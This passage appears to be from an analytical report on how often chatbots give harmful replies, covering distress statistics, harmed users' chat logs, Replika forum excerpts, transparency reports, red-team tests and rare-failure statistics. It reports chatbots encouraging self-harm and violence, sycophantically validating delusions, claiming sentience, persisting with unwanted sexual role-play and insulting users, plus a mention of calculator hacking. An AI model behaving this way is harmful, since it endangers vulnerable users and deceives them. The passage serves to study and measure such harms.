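These conversations were riskier than average even before Gemini was given the profiles, so the increase can't simply be added to the original one in five. If the scores of the other 9,898 health conversations had stayed the same, the overall rate would have risen from about 22% to about 28%.

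The share of high-risk conversations rose most for fitness and lifestyle, from 28–38% without the profiles to 55–68% with them, depending on the country. It rose nearly as much for emotional conversations. In one from Brazil, ChatGPT gave seemingly sensible advice on building a closer relationship with a relative, but the user had previously disclosed that this relative had abused them as a child.

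Some of the increase may come from the new instructions rather than the new facts. Gemini had to consider how each part of the profile might make the user vulnerable, and could lower the score by a point for highly vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, although the definitions of those scales had not changed. But Gemini gave those ratings after going through the user's vulnerabilities, so the instructions could have affected them too. A better test would be to give Gemini another person's profile. If the high-risk share rose almost as much, the instructions would explain most of the increase.

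ChatGPT may also not have had access to everything in the profile when it answered. The profile covers what ChatGPT could have known if it had remembered every earlier conversation. The gym advice was equally dangerous to the user either way, but it was a failure to use available information only if ChatGPT could see the earlier conversation.

### People in distress, and bad replies to them

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It also reported how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines for such conversations.

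| Sign of distress | Weekly users who show it | Messages that show it | Reported fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The two middle columns describe users, and only the last describes ChatGPT's behaviour. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the 0.15% for suicide risk into 1.2 million people a week. That is the number of people who may be in danger, not the number ChatGPT harmed. Many of them may have received a careful reply and a helpline number.

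The fall in bad replies doesn't give a rate either, because OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the update.

Williams and colleagues later measured the closest absolute rates, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Dividing their rates for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance by the message shares in the table does not reliably give the chance that a distressed user receives a bad reply. The results would be about 7% for self-harm, 52% for psychosis or mania, and 107% for emotional attachment, and a probability cannot exceed 100%.

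The last result is not a failure rate, and the other two are no more trustworthy. The October update covered ChatGPT's faster default model, while the later rates cover a different model several months afterwards and may use different definitions. ChatGPT can also encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it. To give a failure rate, OpenAI would have to report what share of ChatGPT's replies were bad in conversations where users showed distress.

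Even the share of users in distress is uncertain. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. With signs of psychosis or mania in only one message in 10,000, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

OpenAI reported a larger improvement on deliberately difficult conversations than in real traffic. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in the difficult conversations rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance, so failures fell by about 90% and 95%. In real traffic, where there was less room for improvement, OpenAI estimated reductions of 65% and 80%.

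Psychiatrists and psychologists also found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so even specialists would not produce a single definite rate. Clinicians checking the health conversations from the four countries would have the same problem.

OpenAI published two updates in the first half of 2026, but neither supplied the missing figures. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, has no new figures on distress or bad replies. It reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a California court has combined several lawsuits over mental health.

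The May update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), deals with requests that look harmless on their own but can indicate danger if the user has already shown signs of distress, perhaps in a different conversation. OpenAI has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in rare, serious cases.

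On tests designed to be difficult, the May changes raised the rate of safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. Both figures are again relative improvements, given without a starting rate. The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not have helped the person who wanted to tone their muscles.

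### Conversations chosen because someone came to harm

Large samples of ordinary traffic contain few cases of serious harm, and privacy rules usually prevent outsiders from reading the conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, instead obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot.

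Some of the 19 participants volunteered through a survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded anyone whose logs showed no evidence of delusions.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. Around four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 things a user or chatbot might do and had Gemini 3 Flash check every message for them. It found that chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for example because they told users that their ideas had historic importance.

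People who checked 560 of Gemini's labels agreed with 78%, so these percentages are approximate. The researchers recommend "healthy uncertainty" about proportions based on a language model's labels.

The logs are most useful for showing how such conversations develop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The chatbot's declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked for longer and invited the declarations. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

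The researchers read all the messages that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%, or roughly seven messages. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages and encouraged it after 33%, although one passage of the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17%. In one case, a man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

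These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. They could have found the same 19 logs whether chatbots had harmed a few dozen people or a few hundred thousand. In ordinary Claude traffic, Sharma and colleagues found severe distortion of a user's picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. The definitions and models differ, but much of the difference from the Stanford logs must come from how the two teams chose their conversations.

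The 19 logs also can't show that a chatbot's claims of sentience cause delusions, because the study didn't compare them with logs from heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots claimed sentience just as often with those users, the claims would be a much less likely cause of the delusions. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many of the behaviours they counted also occur in harmless conversations.

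A larger collection has the same limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the beliefs. More than half of all reports mentioned social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

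The raters read unverified accounts of what had happened, not the conversations themselves. The researchers say the reports provide no estimate of prevalence and no evidence that chatbots caused the harm. The Stanford team also found participants through the Human Line Project, so some people may appear in both studies, which makes the studies' agreement weaker evidence. The reports are still a good reason to look for the same pattern in a sample not selected for harm.

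### Companion apps

People often tell companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI about loneliness, grief and relationships, and an insult from a companion may hurt more than one from a spreadsheet assistant. Researchers have no access to these apps' conversation logs, so they rely on what users post or donate.

The largest collection comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. They downloaded posts from March 2017 to March 2023 on Reddit's main Replika forum and used software to extract the text from screenshots of conversations. This gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. They labelled 2,000 by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest. They concluded that 10,371 of the excerpts (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour by Replika.

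GPT-4o probably flagged too many excerpts as harmful. People labelled a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found harm in 454 of them, or 22.7%. The published total implies that GPT-4o found harm in nearly 30% of the excerpts it labelled, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The categories include many harms that a toxicity detector would miss. In one excerpt, a parent said their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The researchers classed this as "disregard", which made up 13.2% of the harmful cases. False or misleading information made up another 18.7%.

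Sexual misconduct was the largest category after misinformation, with 1,678 cases, or 16.3% of the harmful cases and 4.7% of all the excerpts. In a typical case, Replika continued a sexual role-play after the user had told it to stop. Users who wanted only a friend, and some who were under age, also reported sexual advances. The category also includes any sexual conversation with a minor and replies that made light of unethical sexual behaviour.

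Verbal abuse accounted for 658 cases, or 1.9% of all excerpts. In one unprovoked case, a user asked Replika what it had learned about them, and it answered, "You're a failure."

Zhang and colleagues distinguish harm that Replika started from harm that the user started, but they give only examples of each, without counts. Users provoked some of the violent replies. In a popular challenge on the forum, they gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do and posted the results.

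Even the clear cases are hard to turn into a rate, because people chose which excerpts to post. The average contributor posted three or four over the six years, out of what may have been thousands of messages. Replika reportedly had more than 10 million users by 2023, so about one in a thousand contributed. As with other shared conversations, people may have posted the most shocking replies and withheld the most humiliating ones. The excerpts prove that Replika made unwanted advances and insulted people without provocation, but not whether this happened to one user in ten or one in a thousand.

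The collection is also old. Replika's makers removed erotic role-play in early 2023, after complaints about unwanted advances, and restored it for some users a month later. Rates from before these changes may not apply to the current app. The collection is not fully independent of *Illusions of Intimacy* either, whose screenshots of companion chats also came from Reddit and from some of the same years.

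Donated conversations are less likely to show only memorable moments. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. They found that Replika tended to respond to distress with follow-up questions and warmth, while Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users talk to many different characters.

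But that study was about how companions respond to vulnerable users, and its seven categories of reply include none for sexual or hostile messages. The researchers also kept only 145 of the transcripts, after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. Zhang and colleagues found much of Replika's sexual misconduct and most of its physical aggression in role-play. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 35.7% of Character.AI's replies labelled harmful, but its users were simulated.

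## Why transparency reports and safety tests do not give an everyday rate

The biggest AI companies publish regular safety reports and test their models before release, but neither the reports nor the tests show what share of everyday replies are harmful. The reports mostly count what users did and how the company responded, and the tests use messages chosen for their difficulty.

### What the companies' reports count

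The number of banned accounts does not measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. If Anthropic bans a man for asking Claude how to build a bomb, the number goes up even if Claude refused to answer. If Claude tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the answer is harmful, but Anthropic bans nobody and the number stays the same.

Four companies have current reports: OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

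| Company | Period | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 child-safety reports; 794 government requests for user data |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 11.4 million banned accounts; 398,000 appeals; 42,000 bans overturned; 15,079 child-safety reports |
| Microsoft | 2025 | More than 11,000 reported problems, of which over 600 became full safety or security cases |
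| Google | 2025 | More than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make its products produce harmful content |

None of the four appears to give a rate of harmful replies, and there doesn't seem to be a published rate for Meta's AI assistant or xAI's Grok either. Meta's regular enforcement reports cover what people post on Facebook and Instagram.

The child-safety figures count reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes them on to the police. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching images against databases of known abuse material, so most of the reports concern what people uploaded to Claude, not what Claude wrote. OpenAI's total is more than eight times as high, but ChatGPT has far more users, and OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image.

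Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half, and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than sixteen times as many as a year earlier. Claude gained users over that time, and Anthropic may also have become stricter or better at finding violations.

The definition may also have changed. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 page adds violations of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The 11.4 million could therefore include people who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country.

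Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. It reversed the ban in about 3% of appeals in the first half of 2025 and 11% a year later. But most banned users never appeal, and the rate of mistaken bans doesn't measure the quality of Claude's answers.

Government requests have even less to do with harmful replies, since most are legal demands for information about a user. OpenAI received 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026, perhaps because more investigators had realised that chat records could be useful evidence.

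Microsoft's report classes 13.0% of its 2025 cases as "AI-derived harm". This is a share of the cases that reached Microsoft's security team, often through outside researchers looking for weaknesses, so it is not a rate of harmful answers in ordinary use. If the percentage refers to the 600 or so full cases, it represents about 80 of them. Calculating a rate would require the number of Copilot replies in the same year, which Microsoft doesn't give.

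Google's count of 350 exercises shows how much testing the company did to find problems, but not how many problems its users ran into. Google says it also monitors its products after launch, partly by evaluating logs, so it may already have most of what it needs to calculate a rate.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services deal with illegal and harmful content, requires further reports. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts removing an item and closing the user's account as two actions, and puts warnings in the same category as suspensions. It lists user complaints under the violation the user alleged, even if it found no violation.

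Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude's website and app that fall under the Act. Anthropic says the official templates are not always suitable for such a service, which is plausible because the EU designed them mainly for services where people publish things for others to see.

### How social platforms measure prevalence

Social media companies have published rates of harmful content for years. Meta, for example, estimates the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook, meaning the share of views that are of hate speech, by sampling views of posts and having reviewers judge whether each post breaks its rules. It counts views rather than posts because a hateful post can do more harm when more people see it.

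YouTube's violative view rate is the estimated share of all views that went to videos that broke its rules. YouTube bases the estimate on a sample of videos that reviewers check. For the last three months of 2020, the rate was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000.

Facebook's figures also show why a count of enforcement actions can't replace a rate. Meta acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and 31.5 million in the second quarter of 2021. Over the same period, the prevalence of hate speech fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 to about 5. Someone who saw only the enforcement counts would probably have concluded that hate speech on Facebook was becoming more common.

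A chatbot company could do the same with replies. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's reply, so a random sample of replies is nearly the same as a random sample of views. Williams and colleagues measured such rates for ChatGPT, but the rates come from a research paper and OpenAI does not update them every quarter. They also rely on a language model's judgement, whereas Meta and YouTube used human reviewers.

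A prevalence figure published by a chatbot company would still depend on the company's own rules, as OpenAI's rates do. It would also be harder for outsiders to check than Meta's or YouTube's figures, because outsiders can view public posts and videos but not private chats.

### One model with two failure rates

OpenAI publishes percentages for harmful replies with each new model, but most of them are test scores. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 21.0% of OpenAI's challenging prompts for harassment. In real ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies (0.063%), about 1/330 of the test rate.

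Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. OpenAI built the test from real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, and such messages are rare. If 302 of every 100,000 ordinary messages were as hard as the ones in the test, and GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of those and none of the others, it would produce harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, though a user who mostly asks about recipes might never send one of the hard messages.

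It would be convenient if we could simply divide every test score by 330, but the gap is different for each type of harm.

| Category | Failures on the test | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

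Sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real conversations, even though violence was a much bigger problem in the test. We would expect this if people ask for erotica far more often than for gore, because a test score doesn't account for how often each kind of request comes up.

The gap between test results and everyday rates also changes from model to model. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, failures on the harassment test fell from 24.1% to 21.0%, while the measured rate in ChatGPT rose from 32.0 to 63.4 per 100,000. Some of that rise may be due to changes in what people typed, but anyone relying on the test alone would have thought harassment had become slightly rarer.

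A model with a perfect test score can also give harmful answers in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, but its rate in real use corresponds to about 80 bad replies in OpenAI's sample of 700,000. It also had a perfect score on extremism, where the rate corresponds to about 32 bad replies in the same sample. A model can learn to handle every message in a fixed test set and still fail on messages outside it.

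Williams and colleagues tried to convert the test scores into everyday rates. For each category, they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to the test scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. For harassment this gave 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the true 63.4 than the 36.5 that deployment simulation had forecast. For sexual content it gave 53.9, about half the true rate. For non-violent wrongdoing it gave 0.7, which was 16 times too low because the perfect test score pulled the estimate down.

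Three earlier models are very few points for fitting a line. The conversion also requires real rates for those models, so an outsider with only the test scores could not use it.

OpenAI's difficult tests are useful for checking whether a new model still makes earlier models' mistakes and whether a fix worked. An engineer trying to stop ChatGPT from insulting people would learn more from a few hundred messages that often provoke insults than from a few hundred random ones, which would most likely provoke none.

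### Tests with invented users

Outside groups also run tests, and news reports often present the results as if they described ordinary use. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about topics such as self-harm, extreme diets and drugs. The group judged more than half of 1,200 replies harmful.

The 1,200 replies came from 60 prompts that the researchers had written to see whether ChatGPT would give harmful help. The result is worrying because a real child could send the same messages. But to turn it into a rate for teenagers, we would need to know how often they ask such things, which the test did not measure. If one in 1,000 messages from teenagers were of this kind, and half of those got a harmful answer, the rate would be one in 2,000. If it were one message in 50, the rate would be one in 100.

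The supposed child had also asked for most of the harmful replies in this test. That does not make them acceptable, since companies are supposed to protect children from some of the things they ask for. But the result doesn't help much if an adult wants to know how often a chatbot will give a harmful answer that the user didn't ask for.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* reports that 15.2% of 1,674 replies from Replika were harmful in its main test, and 35.7% of Character.AI's replies were harmful in a supplementary analysis. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash play nine people, with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. One was an "incel", a man who blames women for his lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist helped choose the descriptions of these people.

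Each invented person first chatted with Replika about childhood, work and hobbies, because companion apps can behave differently with a new user. The scenarios that followed ran up to 15 messages each and covered subjects such as self-harm, drug use and violent fantasies. A second program checked every message before it went to Replika and sent back any that were out of character to be rewritten.

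The researchers used these scenarios because "sensitive or risky topics may not arise on their own" in open conversation. That is a good reason to write scenarios, but it also means the results are not everyday rates. Harmful replies were most common, at 62.5%, when people with eating disorders talked about making up for what they had eaten, for example by vomiting. If the study had used more scenarios like that one and fewer about money, the overall rate would have been higher than 15.2%, even if Replika had behaved the same way.

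A more recent test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found even higher failure rates. It ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a simulated teenager aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote the 106 situations it began with. A language model judged the chatbots on 22 criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, or 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to focus on safety.

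These percentages are shares of criteria, not of replies. A chatbot could fail a criterion by giving dangerous advice, but also by missing a hint about suicide or not suggesting a trusted adult. The 43.3% therefore means that when a teenager is in serious trouble, chatbots often fail to do something clinicians think they should, not that nearly half of what chatbots write to teenagers is harmful.

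### What difficult tests can find

Rare failures are still important to know about, but a random sample of conversations might never reveal them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a failure. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, it could still happen regularly.

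Tests can also show what makes a chatbot fail. Mock and colleagues copied a conversation partway through and continued each copy differently. In one copy the teenager accepted the chatbot's refusal, and in another the teenager pushed back. Without the special instructions, pushing back raised the failure rate by 10 to 12 percentage points on medication, drug misuse and diagnosing mental illness. In real logs, teenagers who push back may differ from the others in many ways, so it would be hard to tell whether pushing back caused the failures.

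In tests using the same method, the special instructions cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. With or without them, chatbots failed to respond properly in about three quarters of the conversations involving self-harm and in 52% of those with indirect signs of suicide risk. A company can act on these results without knowing how many teenagers are in these situations.

Developers can also run safety tests before anyone gets hurt. If they waited until enough suicidal teenagers had used a chatbot to measure a reliable rate, they would act far too late. Outsiders can't read companion apps' logs, so testing with invented users may be their only way to see how an app handles a dangerous conversation from beginning to end.

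There is a way to combine the strengths of tests and random samples, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Researchers deliberately pick more of the risky conversations and then correct for having done so. Suppose a quick automatic check puts 1% of conversations in a risky group. Graders read 10,000 conversations from that group and find 200 failures (2%), then read 10,000 of the others and find one (0.01%). The overall rate is

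0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

or about 30 in 100,000. A purely random sample of 20,000 conversations would have contained about six failures, too few to learn much from. But the single failure among the ordinary conversations accounts for a third of the estimate, so researchers can't neglect those. The method also needs real conversations, and invented ones can't take their place.

### What the law requires

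AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois do not appear to require companies to publish how often their chatbots give harmful replies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It mainly covers catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027, but will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

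The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. This produces test results and incident counts, neither of which shows how often chatbots give harmful answers in ordinary use.

From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This count is closer to a measure of everyday harm, but a referral is usually a good reply to someone in danger. The count could rise because more users were suicidal or because the chatbot got better at noticing them, and it leaves out users the chatbot should have referred but didn't.

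The Digital Services Act may be more useful. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act, a status for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

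The EU's Digital Services Act does not require a rate of harmful replies, but it lets approved researchers request data from the largest services to study such risks. Researchers with a random sample of ChatGPT's replies could measure a rate themselves. It is far from certain, though, that OpenAI would have to hand over private conversations, even with the names removed. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the European Commission begins to supervise the company.

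## From a rate per message to the number of people affected

Even with a random sample of ChatGPT's replies, researchers could estimate only the share of replies that are harmful, not the chance that a particular person gets one this year.

### The chance of getting at least one

Suppose every reply has the same chance *p* of being harmful and no reply affects the next. The chance that one reply is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* replies are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore

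1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI's graders flagged unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking. If every reply carried that same risk independently, the chance of at least one flagged reply in 1,000 would be 1 − (1 − 0.000037)^1,000, or about 3.6%.

The average ChatGPT user would get 1,000 replies in about 40 weeks. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University page on research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. That is about 25 messages per user per week.

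The table applies the same formula to three of GPT-5.4's measured rates.

| Category | Per 100,000 replies | Chance in 100 replies | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 31% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 10% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The assumption that every reply carries the same risk must be wrong, because the arithmetic is correct but some of the results are hard to believe. According to the table, two thirds of people who only ask about spreadsheets would get disallowed sexual content within 1,000 replies. A programmer who sends 100 messages a day about code and never mentions self-harm would have a 74% chance of getting unsafe help with it within a year.

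### Why most people's risk is probably below average

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version of the formula that gives each message its own risk:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the total risk often comes from the few messages most likely to get a harmful answer. A programmer's messages might all have a self-harm risk of almost zero, while a person in crisis could send several risky ones in a single night.

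If 1,000 people each get 1,000 replies, a rate of 3.7 bad replies per 100,000 would mean about 37 bad replies in total. The number of people affected depends on how those 37 are distributed among them.

| Who gets the 37 replies | People who get at least one | Risk for most people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to | 36 | 3.6% |
| 1% of people get nine tenths of them | 13 | 0.4% |
| 1% of people get all of them | 10 | 0% |

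In the middle row, each of the ten high-risk people has about a 96% chance of getting at least one bad reply. Everyone else's risk is about a tenth of what the simple formula gives.

If the measured rate is right, 37 in every million replies give unsafe help with self-harm. If 1,000 people get 1,000 replies each on average, at most 37 of them, or 3.7%, can be affected. The number is lower if some people get more than one of the unsafe replies. There is no useful lower limit, since one person could in principle get all 37.

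OpenAI's estimates suggest that the risk is quite concentrated. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in an estimated 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. If people send an average of 25 messages a week, that is one such message a week for every 400 users. Only about one user in 1,400 showed these signs, so each of them probably sent three or four such messages. The same calculation gives about five messages per person for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Replies that feed delusions or dependence presumably go mostly to the users who show these signs.

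The ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected in four countries provide a rough test of the simple formula. The 754 people who asked about health averaged about 21 health conversations each, and about 22% of those conversations were high-risk. If everyone had had 21 conversations with the same 22% risk, more than 99% of people would have had at least one high-risk conversation, but only about 57% did. Some people probably asked about health far more often than others, and some probably asked riskier questions, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

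Williams and colleagues don't break down OpenAI's own rates by user or by conversation length. The roughly 26 replies flagged for self-harm could therefore have gone to 26 people or fewer, and we can't tell whether flagged replies were more common in long conversations than in short ones.

The number of messages people send also varies from person to person and over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Even if the risk per message stays the same, a new user's weekly risk will tend to rise.

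### A small rate and billions of messages

An event that is unlikely for any one person can still happen often. If 3.7 of every 100,000 replies contain unsafe help with self-harm, and ChatGPT answers 2.5 billion messages a day, there would be 92,500 such replies a day, or about 650,000 a week. Those replies would reach at most one in about 1,100 weekly users.

This calculation assumes that the conversations OpenAI measured represent all of ChatGPT's traffic, and they probably don't. The sample left out the faster models that most people use. If those models fail twice as often, the true number could be almost twice as high.

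The rate is also uncertain. The sample contained so few flagged replies that the daily number could, by chance alone, be anywhere between about 60,000 and 135,000. False alarms could also inflate the number. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, about 25,000 of the 92,500 would be mistakes.

The traffic figure of 2.5 billion messages a day is also old, though Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a regularly updated guide, describes it as still the latest daily figure that OpenAI has officially disclosed. ChatGPT has grown since then, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If they each send as many messages as users did in mid-2025, ChatGPT now gets about 4.3 billion messages a day. If the rate of unsafe replies is also unchanged, about 160,000 replies a day would contain unsafe help with self-harm. OpenAI has since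 released newer models, so this figure shows the scale of the problem and is not an estimate of what happens today.

### What a sample cannot rule out

If researchers check 100,000 replies and find no failures of a certain kind, such failures may still happen, but the researchers can work out how common they could be.

If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n replies is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a true rate above 3/n would produce a sample with no harmful replies less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit and call this shortcut the rule of three.

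The table shows this limit for samples of different sizes, and how many failures a day it would allow at 2.5 billion messages.

| Replies checked, with no failures | Upper limit per 100,000 | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 | 75,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.43 | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 0.03 | 750 |

Sheahan and Carroll give the second row's figure for their sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If an outside researcher replayed that many conversations and found no unsafe help with self-harm, the true rate could still be close to the one OpenAI measured.

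Even with one failure found in 100,000 replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. All of these limits also assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it misses half, the upper limits double.

OpenAI says its deployment simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies, about the size OpenAI had for three of its four models, would have a 37% chance of containing no examples of a failure that occurs once in every 200,000 messages on average. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that failure would still happen 12,500 times a day.

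Kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for are even harder to discover. Williams and colleagues used an automatic audit to search about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new types of misaligned behaviour, and it found none. They assumed that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. They could be confident that a type would appear that often only if its true rate was at least 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 expected cases in the sample.

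A new type of failure with a rate of 1 per 100,000 would have had only about a 17% chance of appearing ten times, though it would have happened about 25,000 times a day at mid-2025 traffic. The audit might have detected it from fewer examples or missed it. There is also little evidence that ten examples are enough. When the researchers tested the audit on older models, it detected calculator hacking, but this was a single, fairly common type of failure.

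### Estimating rarer failures

A larger random sample soon becomes impractical. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of size n will almost always contain no examples of a failure much rarer than one in n. The result would look the same whether the true rate was one in 10 billion or 10 billion times lower. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for them to happen.

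Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. The same message might get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once, so even a message that has only ever got refusals carries some measurable risk. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the chance of a bad reply for each of, say, 1,000 test messages. Researchers can do this by asking for many replies to each message or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
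2. Take the ten riskiest messages and measure how quickly the risk climbs towards the very top, for example from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1%.
3. Extend that trend to the riskiest 0.001%, which is roughly the worst message to expect among 100,000.

Plotting −log(−log p) for each risk p against the logarithm of the number of messages gives a nearly straight line. When the researchers used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasting the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole set of messages was harder. With 1,000 test messages, those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method.

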